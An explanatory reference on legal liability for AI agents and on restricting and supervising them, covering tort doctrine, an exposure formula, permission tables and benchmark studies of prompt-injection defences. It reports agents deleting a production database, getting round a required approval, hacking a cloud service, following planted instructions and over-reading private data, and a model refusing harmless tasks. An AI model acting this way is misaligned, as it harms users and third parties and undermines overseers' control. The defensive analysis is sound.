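# Restricting what AI systems may do, and supervising them, to limit liability

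## What legal exposure does an AI system create, and which parts of it can be controlled?

An organisation that uses an AI system may have to pay for the harm the system causes. Its liability exposure is the loss it can expect from damages, penalties and the cost of defending claims. The subject has become pressing because many AI systems now act as well as write. A company can give an AI agent a browser, a payment card and a login to its customer database, and let it buy, delete or reply for hours without anyone approving the steps. In April 2026, the press reported that a coding agent had deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cites the incident as an example of how agents can act in ways their owners neither foresee nor control.

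Organisations limit this exposure in three main ways. They restrict the system by removing actions from its choice set (everything it can do, given its tools, permissions and limits) or by limiting their size, number or location. They supervise it, with people who check, approve, sample or can stop what it does. Or they stage its autonomy, starting with a narrow, closely watched system and loosening the limits as evidence of reliability builds up. All of these can make harm rarer. A firm can also arrange for someone else to pay for the harm, which looks much the same on the firm's own books but leaves the harm just as common.

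### The parties

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses another company's AI to analyse patient scans. In a hospital, this case would involve four parties. The developer is the company that made the system, the deployer is the hospital that put it to use, and the supervisor is the doctor who checks its readings. The injured party is the patient whose tumour both the system and the doctor missed, and who may not know that an AI was involved.

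Real supply chains are longer, with separate firms supplying the model, the tools and the finished agent, but control is divided in a similar way. The developer shapes the model's underlying behaviour but knows little about where it will be used. The deployer knows the use and, although it can do little about the model itself, it chooses the tools and permissions and decides whether a person must approve an action. The deployer therefore does most of the restricting and supervising. The IMDA paper, written by a working group of lawyers, starts from each party's control in deciding what care that party owed.

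### The routes to liability

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. It is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable type of loss. A pharmacy that lets an AI agent refill prescriptions with no cap on the dose risks such a claim.

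The unpredictability of AI offers limited protection from liability, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not how it came about. In the IMDA paper's example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may never have imagined theft, but could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. The type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it occurs, and the paper accepts that general-purpose agents may one day cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen, for which no party might be liable.

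A wider gap is that negligence law covers purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer's carelessness led its AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer, no one, including the developer, would be liable to that customer in negligence under existing American doctrine. Office agents mostly handle money and information, so much of the harm they can cause may fall into this gap unless a contract or statute covers it.

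Failing to supervise an AI agent can itself be negligent. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply two American rules about human agents to AI. A principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts, is liable for negligent selection if it chooses the agent without reasonable checks and a third party is harmed as a result. It is liable for negligent supervision if it then fails to monitor or control the agent reasonably. A firm that let an AI purchasing agent place orders for months without checking the log would be exposed to a claim of negligent supervision.

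English law treats professionals similarly. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement on which Whittaker advised. A professional may be negligent for failing to validate an AI's output effectively, but also for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have, so keeping the system switched off is not a complete defence.

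*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how American product liability law came to distinguish manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its blueprint, from dangerous designs and inadequate warnings. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, however careful they were. Most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and a warning by whether it was reasonable. An AI agent that can wipe a database without a confirmation step might have a defective design, and an agent sold without notice that it sometimes invents refund policies might have an inadequate warning.

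Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product. Herbosch expects courts to classify AI agents as products, and Sharkey argues that they should, given the scale of the harm AI can do. In England, strict product liability currently covers AI only when it is built into something tangible, such as a robot. The European Union's revised rules cover AI systems that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

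The actions an AI system can take are plausibly part of its design, so failing to limit them can count as a defect. Human monitoring is harder to treat as part of the design. If a developer's staff fail to notice that a customer is misusing a model, Ramakrishnan sees no plausible basis for calling the model defective, so the claim has to rest on negligence.

Vicarious liability is a separate route. It makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a hospital's doctor carelessly accepts a bad AI reading, the hospital is liable on ordinary principles. The case is harder when no employee did anything wrong. In English law, nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it is not a legal person. For the United States, the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that the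 doctrine "could plausibly be extended" to AI agents. One obstacle is that the standard American definition of agency, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), requires the agent both to act under the principal's control and to agree to do so. Software can meet the first condition but not obviously the second.

Under a theory of agency, the vendor of an AI system could be directly liable, as well as the user. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

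Regulators can also act without waiting for an injured party to sue. The US Justice Department sued Meta over algorithms that allegedly let advertisers target housing adverts by legally protected characteristics. The settlement of June 2022 required the company to develop a new system for delivering adverts, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The cost of such a redesign is not tied to what any individual lost.

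### How much care is reasonable

In economic terms, a party should take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. American lawyers call this test the Hand formula, after a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. If an AI agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of sending $1 million to the wrong account with no way to recover it, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A careful firm would add a confirmation step that removes the risk for $4,000 a year, but may reasonably leave it out if it costs $40,000 a year.

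Sharkey uses the same terms for products liability, describing the precautions it is meant to induce as those "cost justified in terms of damages averted". Under the California negligence instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, with no formula for comparing costs and benefits. The instruction on defective design is closer to a cost-benefit test, because it lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Under this instruction, once the claimant has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the burden shifts to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

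This test does not require perfect supervision. Herbosch observes that a deployer could in theory avoid damage by verifying every output by hand, but that doing so would remove much of the reason for having the system. The IMDA group found it hard to say what level of safeguards is "reasonable", but suggested a graduated scheme, with monitoring for routine, low-risk tasks and human authorisation for more significant decisions.

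### A formula for exposure

The quantities in the test fit into one line of bookkeeping. The formula is this reference's own, and no court uses it:

exposure = n × p × (1 − d) × H × s

Here n is the number of actions the system takes in a year, and p is the chance that a given action is harmful. The share of harmful actions that review catches in time is d, and H is the average loss from each one that gets through. The share of that loss that the law assigns to the party doing the calculation is s.

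Restriction lowers n (by withdrawing a tool), p (by keeping the system to the kinds of case it handles well) or H (by capping payments). Review raises d. Contracts and legal rules change s, but they do not by themselves make harm less frequent.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent performs 100,000 actions a year on customers' claims. One action in a thousand is harmful, the average loss is $5,000, and the insurer bears all of it, so s is 1. With no review, the exposure is 100,000 × 0.001 × $5,000, or $500,000 a year. If people review every action at $2 each and catch 60% of the harmful ones, the exposure falls to $200,000. The insurer spends $200,000 to prevent $300,000 of harm, so the review passes the test.

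Suppose next that a tenth of the actions, perhaps the largest payouts, cause 70% of the loss. If the insurer bars the system from taking them, $150,000 of harm remains and the insurer pays nothing for review, but it loses whatever those 10,000 actions were worth. It could instead allow these actions and review only them.

| Choice | Harm left | Cost of review | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $500,000 | none | none |
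| Review every action | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |
| Review only the risky tenth | $290,000 | $20,000 | none |
| Remove the risky tenth | $150,000 | none | whatever 10,000 actions were worth |

Reviewing the risky tenth costs $20,000 and, at the same catch rate, prevents $210,000 of harm. Reviewing the other 90,000 actions costs $180,000 and prevents only $90,000, so that part of the blanket review fails the test even though the whole passes. Removing the risky actions beats blanket review if they were worth less than $25 each, and beats targeted review only if they were worth less than $16 each.

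The formula leaves out penalties and defence costs, which need not be proportional to the harm. Its result is also an average over many years, and one very large loss can ruin a firm whose average looks affordable. The terms can also change within the same arrangement. A member of the IMDA group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the approval and put the fix into production, so d was zero for that action, however good a reviewer he was.

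### Reducing harm and shifting it

Leaving insurers aside, the values of s for the developer, deployer, supervisor and injured party add up to one, so if one party lowers its share, another's must rise. In the insurer's unreviewed case, a contract that halves s shifts $250,000 of harm to another party, whereas halving p prevents that much harm.

A hypothetical in the IMDA paper shows the limits of such a contract. A company offers a personal assistant agent on terms that make users responsible for whatever it does. A user, Alice, tells the agent to ask her before any high-impact action, then sends it to book a class that opens at midnight. The cloud service holding her details is down and Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks the service, disrupting it and exposing strangers' files. The terms may move some of the loss from the company to Alice, but they do not ordinarily bind the cloud service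 or the strangers, who never agreed to them. They also did not make the hack less likely. The group worried that every firm in a chain would disclaim responsibility in this way until the end user bore the risk.

The law limits how far defendants can disclaim liability or shift blame. Some jurisdictions restrict unfair disclaimers, and California bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously. Whittaker notes that in England, a body with a non-delegable duty, such as the one a hospital trust owes its patients, cannot escape liability by blaming the developer of a faulty tool.

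Supervision can also change s, in either direction. Herbosch points out that under a negligence rule, the victim bears any harm that remains after the injurer has taken due care. If a court accepted the insurer's blanket review as reasonable care, the damages the insurer owed could drop from $500,000 to nothing while customers kept losing $200,000 a year. Under strict liability, the insurer would still owe the $200,000. A drop in a firm's payouts is therefore weak evidence that its system is causing less harm.

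Controlling an AI system can also increase a party's liability. Gabison and Xian note that courts consider control when deciding whether a worker is an employee, for whose wrongs the employer is liable, or a contractor, for whose wrongs it generally is not. Some members of the IMDA group argued similarly that the more control a party has over how an AI agent is built and used, the stronger the case that it owes a duty to the people the agent harms. A deployer that supervises an agent closely may therefore prevent much harm but be liable for more of the harm that still occurs.

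## How is the set of actions open to an AI system restricted?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as "refund $40 to customer 118". The software reads the request, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which writes its next request. The model cannot move money or delete a file without this software, so a deployer that controls the software also controls which actions the agent can take.

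### Instructions and enforced limits

A deployer that wants its customer-service agent to stop issuing refunds could write "do not issue refunds" in the prompt, the instructions that the model receives, or set the software to reject refund requests. The instruction makes the model less likely to request a refund, but if the model requests one anyway, the customer gets the money, so refunds are still in the choice set. The software setting removes them from the set because any request fails. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, where the program enforces the permission rules and instructions affect only what the model tries to do.

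Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared restricting tools by prompt with restricting them by software, using 200 tasks designed to tempt three models into using tools outside their role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt named the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate fell to between 4% and 37%. When separate software removed the forbidden tools from the list the model received, the rate was zero.

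The zero rate follows from the design and would hold for any model. The other rates are less general because all three models were small or old by 2026 standards and the test forced them to pick a tool every time. When Uppala let the models decline in a further test, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, called no tool for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy.

More capable models also break written rules, particularly when they lack the facts needed to apply those rules. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, office tasks that would breach company policy. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a file meant only for HR and managers, but nothing visible to the agent shows this. The agents broke the policy in 286 of 300 risky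 runs. Adding general policy rules to the prompt cut this to 122. With those rules, violation rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

Enforcement software also depends on information about the organisation's files and the people who may receive them. Wu and Gong built a checker that looks up each file and recipient in a model of the organisation, and it classified 93% of runs correctly. They also deleted some of the organisation's records at random and retested the checker on a set of violations it had caught in full. With 10% of the records gone, it caught 87% of the violations on average, and with 40% gone, it caught 62%. A deployer that wants to keep HR files private therefore has to label them, whatever software it buys.

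Where the rules and facts are in place, enforcement can help an agent do its job properly. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a policy monitor called FORGE raised the pass rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%.

### Tools and their arguments

The most basic restriction is a list of permitted tools. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model. A rule that denies only some uses, such as commands that delete files, leaves the tool visible and blocks those calls when the model makes them.

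A list of permitted tools is often too coarse a restriction. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the list includes that tool, the model can enter any recipient. ToolFence therefore fixes the value of each sensitive argument and permits one use of it. A separate model call derives the rules from the user's request alone, without access to emails or web pages in which an attacker could have planted instructions.

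Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call limits on an AI system's tools "tool fencing". A fence can restrict what a tool reaches, for example by confining a search tool to one collection of documents. It can also restrict the values a tool accepts, so that a form-filling tool rejects any entry in a field reserved for a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists two further limits, one on the data a tool returns to the model and one on the authority an agent can hand to a sub-agent.

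### Read-only access

A read-only agent can look up data but cannot change it. The deployer gives the agent an account without write permission, so the database or cloud service rejects any attempt to write. The agent therefore cannot make a wrong payment or delete data by accident.

Preventing an agent from changing data does not stop it from reading too much. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in banking, healthcare and six other areas that involve private data. An agent asked to check a balance, for example, might also fetch the customer's transaction history and card details. All seven models called more tools than the requests required, averaging from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many, and the excess was largest for vague requests. The standard was strict because it counted any lookup that the user's literal words did not require, and some users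 may have welcomed the extra information. But unnecessary access to personal data conflicts with the principle of data minimisation, even if the agent changes nothing.

A read-only agent can also leak what it reads. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an agent with open internet access might follow them and send customer records to the attacker's site. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run applications across groups of machines. The design blocks all outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses. It draws on a rule of thumb, from the programmer Simon Willison and from Meta, that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something.

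### Narrow and expiring credentials

An agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to use other systems. If it is given an employee's login, it can do everything that the employee can do. It is safer to give each agent its own identity, with access only to the systems its task requires, and a token that soon expires. A stolen token then works only briefly and only on those systems.

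When an agent serves many people, a junior employee might use it to reach records that only managers may see. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent acting for a user can do only what both the user and the agent have permission to do. The model also never sees the credentials, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one way to arrange this, in which a monitor outside the model checks each request and can add the credential to those it allows.

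According to CyberScoop, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also recommends short-lived credentials, along with a verified identity for every agent. The centre released this guidance jointly with CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, and counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

### Caps on spending, number and rate

Some actions are harmless individually but costly in bulk. An agent that can refund up to $100 per customer can still lose $100,000 over 1,000 refunds, so it also needs a cap on the daily total.

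In an example from Podala Narasimha, an agent keeps restarting a failing service although the fault is in a database elsewhere, and every restart makes the outage worse. A cap on the number of changes to any one service stops the loop, and a "circuit breaker" then escalates the incident to a person. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

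### Isolated environments

Coding agents write and run programs, and a program can do anything the machine permits. Limiting an agent to a few tools therefore gives little protection if one of them runs code. A sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and little or no network access, limits what the program can do. In the Kubernetes design, each session gets a new sandbox that holds no credentials and normally has no internet connection.

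Rules about commands cannot replace a sandbox, because they match the text of a command and the same command can take several forms. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code, does not match the equivalent "git -C . push". Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox where the limit has to hold. The University of Vermont similarly notes that an agent can reach files through its built-in file tools or through a program it runs, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

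Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting several limits on an agent. The innermost is a sandbox where the program runs with a restricted set of files. The next layers are network restrictions, limits on the rate of requests to other services, and finally a budget. If the agent gets past an inner limit, the outer ones still restrict the damage it can do.

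### Limits on cases and places

A deployer can also restrict the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to work. Huang and Zhou describe an agent that handles alerts in a telephone company's network. It may fix problems in the two lowest priority classes by itself, but must pass problems in the two highest to a person. Other deployers might limit an agent to customers in one region, or a self-driving car to certain roads.

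How firmly such a limit holds depends on how the cases are sorted. If separate software assigns the priorities, the agent cannot act on an alert marked high-priority. But the agent can act on a serious alert if the model decides which alerts are minor and misjudges it, so the limit then works more like an instruction.

AI agents that deal with the public are often restricted to narrow domains. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted firms including online marketplaces, insurers and financial companies. Some were building customer-facing agents that follow a handbook of standard procedures and refuse to answer when they find no relevant source. These firms accepted agents that were less flexible in solving problems in return for more control.

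### Designs that propose but do not execute

The agent can prepare an action for someone else to carry out. In software development, it can open a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews and merges. In an office, it can save a draft that becomes official only when a person submits it. Safin and Balta call this "write staging". If the draft is wrong, the person discards it and the official record doesn't change. Huang and Zhou's example systems for business lending, contract review and emergency-room triage only make recommendations.

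Prior approval, in which an agent's action waits until a person accepts it, looks similar but can fail differently, because the agent is still able to carry out the action and only the approval step prevents it. In the IMDA group's story, an agent put a bug fix into production without the head of engineering's authorisation, so it must have had access to production. If its credentials had only let it open pull requests, it would have had to wait for him, unless it found other credentials.

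### Deny, allow or ask a person

Most deployments mix these methods, so the software needs a rule for handling each request. Huang and Zhou describe a rule in which the software first blocks anything on a deny list, then runs anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. The deployer draws up the lists by considering whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if wrong.

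Suppose an online shop's checkout starts to fail, and an operations agent receives the alert. Its first request is to read the recent logs. This is on the allow list because reading logs changes nothing, so the request runs at once.

The agent then asks to restart the checkout service. The service will come back, but customers may lose their orders in the meantime, so restarting it is on neither list. The software holds the request and shows an engineer the exact command, the reason for it and a preview of its effect. The engineer approves it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the approval covers only that command with those arguments, and it expires, so the agent cannot use it later to restart something else.

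High impact can justify banning an action even if it is easy to undo. Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs for any agent that reads them to free up capacity by cutting the number of running copies of checkout to zero. The agent follows the instruction and requests the change, but the action is on the deny list, so the software rejects the request without involving the engineer. An engineer could undo the change in minutes by starting the copies again, but the change would close the shop, and an agent has no good reason to make it.

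The order in which a product checks its lists of rules matters when a request matches two of them. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. If a deployer allows all "git" commands but wants to be asked about "git push", Claude Code will stop for approval, while Docker's software will publish the code without asking. A deployer that moved its rules from one product to the other could lose an approval step without noticing.

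The deployer must also decide how to handle requests that nobody foresaw. Huang and Zhou's rule sends them to a person, whereas Podala Narasimha's sample policy rejects them. Asking a person keeps the agent more useful, but it adds to the prompts that people may learn to approve without reading. In either case, under the joint guidance, the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

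### A tiered permission table

The right answer for a given action also depends on where the agent takes it. Software companies usually keep a development environment for trying things out, a staging environment for rehearsing releases, and a production environment that serves customers. Podala Narasimha sets permissions by environment and by type of action:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
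|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read logs and settings) | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose (open a pull request, do a dry run) | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act (restart or resize a service) | automatic | the agent acts and notifies a person | needs approval |
| Delete | needs approval | needs approval | blocked |

Mistakes generally become harder to undo further down the table and more harmful towards the right. Deletion in production is the only action in the table that is removed from the choice set altogether. Where an action requires approval, the agent can still cause harm if the reviewer approves a bad request.

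Two separate programs enforce the limits. A gateway receives all of the agent's tool requests and checks the tool, the arguments and the user. Kubernetes then checks the resulting change against its own rules. If an agent stole a credential and bypassed the gateway, Kubernetes would still check its changes.

Duplicated rules can become inconsistent over time, and Podala Narasimha lists this among the remaining risks. The paper's samples, which are only illustrative, already disagree in two places. The table permits deletion in development with approval, but the sample rule for the second check rejects every agent's attempt to delete a running application. The sample gateway policy mentions restarts only in production and rejects anything it does not mention, so it would block the restarts that the table makes automatic in development. Both errors make the agent less useful but not less safe.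 An error that let through a forbidden action would be more dangerous, and harder to notice because nothing would stop working.

Podala Narasimha's design study reports no measurements of how many attacks the architecture stops or how much it slows work down. The architecture also cannot detect when a permitted action is unwise, such as a restart that satisfies every rule but is the wrong response to the fault.

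### Agency and autonomy

The table combines two separate choices, which Safin and Balta set out as scales of agency (what the system can perceive and change) and autonomy (how far it acts without a person). They adapted the autonomy scale from work by Feng and colleagues and added the agency scale.

| Level | Agency: what the system can do | Autonomy: what the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | work on text that someone supplies | commands each step |
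| 2 | use safe local tools, such as a form checker | works back and forth with the system |
| 3 | read outside sources without changing them | confirms the system's plans |
| 4 | make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts | approves consequential actions |
| 5 | make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments | monitors and can intervene |

A system can have any level of agency with any level of autonomy. A tool that updates government records only when an official tells it to has high agency but low autonomy. An agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard has high autonomy but low agency, because it can only read its sources.

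Safin and Balta argue that the second arrangement is viable even under strict rules. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it takes effect, so the organisation must be able to tolerate the mistakes. If the legislation agent misreads a statute, it produces a bad summary, which does no harm until someone reads it and acts on it. If an agent with the same error rate files contracts on its own, each mistake is a legal document that the organisation has to cancel or appeal. In the exposure formula, high autonomy lowers d, the share of harmful actions that people catch in time, and low agency compensates by keeping down H, the loss from each one that gets through. IMDA's governance framework for AI agents also ties risk to the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and to its level of autonomy.

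Approval does not change an action's level of agency. A payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. A deployer that wants more autonomy without more risk therefore has to change the action itself, for example by having the agent save a payment as a draft instead of sending it.

Safin and Balta draw curves that trade agency against autonomy, but they describe these as qualitative sketches, so the relationship between the scales is only a rough guide. It is also not always obvious how reversible an action is. In one of their examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. At first a person had to approve every email, but once the sorting was accurate enough, the designers involved a person only when the system's confidence was low. Safin and Balta class the emails as reversible because a recipient can send a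 misdirected document back. That is reasonable for a receipt, but if the document contained someone's medical history, sending it back would not undo the disclosure to the wrong department.

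## What does restriction cost, and what harm still gets through?

A rule that stops an agent from emailing a medical file to the wrong department may also stop it from emailing the file to the right one. Researchers measure this loss of useful work by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a restriction and counting how many it completes. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In some runs, an email, file or web page that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, so researchers can also count successful attacks.

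In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200, but it also contains an attacker's instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools cannot allow one and block the other. A stricter limit that treats everything in the notice as untrusted would block the attack, but might also block the rent change.

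### Task completion with and without limits

Loose limits can leave an agent almost as useful as it would be without them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences for an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 76 of the tasks. In one defence, a model read the user's request and chose the tools the job would need, and the agent received only those. Attacks then succeeded in 6.5% of runs. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks, compared with 67.1% with no defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another defence, which left all the tools in place and only marked untrusted text, let 40.2% of attacks succeed.

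CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is much stricter. One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program before the system reads anything else. A second model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a call that would send data to the wrong place. A planted instruction therefore cannot add a step to the plan. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance.

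Later tests found a larger drawback. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents, each with a lead agent that delegates work. They ran the teams with no limits, with CaMeL inside each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL that also keeps untrusted data out of the instructions agents send each other.

| Model | Tasks completed, no limits | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no limits |
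|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack on every model. Most of the tasks lost to the restriction failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, an unrestricted agent that finds an unexpected calendar clash can look for another slot, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for the clash. Fable 5's completion rates cover only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52 even when they were harmless.

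The stronger models' completion rates fell less, presumably because these models write better plans, but they also had less to gain from the limits. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 points, and the limits prevented no attacks because none had succeeded without them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be weak and attacks in larger trials have succeeded against every frontier model tested. The loss is not always small for strong models. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL cut Fable 5's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.9%.

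Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to restrict in this way, because the planner has to anticipate what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to such agents, which kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

Defences that prevent the agent from completing more tasks do not reliably protect better against attacks. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran five defences on AgentDojo's harmless tasks and also tested whether each defence would allow thousands of calls that the agent had not made. The table counts an attack as open if the defence would have allowed every call the attack needed, whether or not the attack would have fooled an agent. The last column gives the share of legitimate calls that the defence refused.

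| Defence | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks left open | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 87.6% | 87.6% | 34 of 609 | 23% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 92.4% | 89.0% | 74 of 581 | 1–3%, on a smaller set |
| Permission Assistant | 85.6% | 74.2% | 25 of 609 | 9% |
| CaMeL | 86.6% | 64.9% | 16 of 609 | 41% |
| AC4A | 85.6% | 50.5% | 46 of 609 | 31% |

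AC4A lowered task completion by 35 points and still left more attacks possible than Progent, which didn't lower completion at all. In both systems, a model writes a policy for each task, but Progent also revises its policy as the agent reads new information. In the rent task, CaMeL blocked the correct change to 1,200. Progent allowed it, but would also have allowed a rent of zero. The completion rates come from single runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

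Sharma and colleagues also wrote ideal permissions from the benchmark's answer key, down to the exact arguments. These left one of 609 attacks open and allowed 91% of the calls the tasks required. Restrictions therefore block useful work in large part because they are written before anyone knows what a task will need.

Stopping the last few attacks can cause the largest loss of completed tasks. In *SPA* (2026), only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded against an agent that planned before reading any data, and the agent completed 53% of its tasks. Further rules on how untrusted data could be used stopped those four attacks but cut completion to 29%. Suppose that one request in a hundred involves an attack and that a blocked task is worth nothing. The extra rules would then be worthwhile only if the harm from a successful attack were at least about 5,700 times the value of a completed task. That could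 be true for a bank's payment system, but it is unlikely for an agent that books meeting rooms.

The choice of rule matters as much as the software that enforces it. FORGE, the policy monitor that helped agents with airline and retail tasks, lowered their completion rate in AgentDojo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a rate of 83.7% with only a simple built-in defence, 62.5% when FORGE enforced a policy on where data came from, and 33.2% under a stricter policy on how data could flow. Both policies kept the success rate of attacks below 1%.

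Completion rates also leave out some drawbacks of restriction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well. An agent that completes every task but interrupts its user ten times would appear to have no drawbacks in the tables above.

### What developers say they gave up

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of their own AI agents. Fifteen had made their agents less adaptable, for example by fixing the steps or the form of the answers. Eight had limited the agent's tools or surroundings. Seven had limited its autonomy, usually by having users confirm actions, and five had limited the difficulty of its goals.

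Twelve of the developers described a trade-off between performance and reducing risk. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Another had replaced a keyword search with an agent, expecting it to be more adaptable, but found its results hard to repeat and now runs it as a "predefined workflow". The most common complaint, from twenty-two developers, was that safeguards made their systems more complex to build and maintain. Six mentioned the extra computing time and money.

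The interviewed developers all worked for one company, and they described what they noticed without measuring how much usefulness was lost. Their accounts still suggest that benchmarks understate this loss, because a benchmark measures performance only on the tasks chosen for it. A team that restricts its agent to easier problems may report a higher completion rate even though the agent does less for its users.

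### The cost of withheld action

Blocking an AI system's action can cause harm as well as inconvenience, depending on what happens instead. The restriction probably makes people safer if a careful specialist takes over at once, but it may do more harm than it prevents if the case waits in a queue or goes to someone who makes more mistakes than the system.

Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent could renew 10,000 heart drug prescriptions a year and would seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000. The pharmacy instead requires a pharmacist to handle the renewals. The pharmacist makes no mistakes, but 3 patients in 1,000 run out of medicine while waiting and are seriously harmed. The restriction prevents 10 serious injuries a year but causes 30. In general, the extra harm from a restriction is the number of cases it withholds from the system, multiplied by the harm per case under the alternative minus the harm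 per case under the system.

The pharmacy's liability exposure may still fall. A patient harmed by the agent could point to a wrong prescription and a log of who issued it. A patient who ran out of medicine would have to show that the pharmacy owed them faster service and that the delay caused the injury, and might never learn that an agent could have renewed the prescription in seconds. For patients harmed by delay, the share of the loss that the law assigns to the pharmacy (s in the exposure formula) is therefore close to zero. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement that professionals may be negligent for failing to use AI leaves room for some of these claims.

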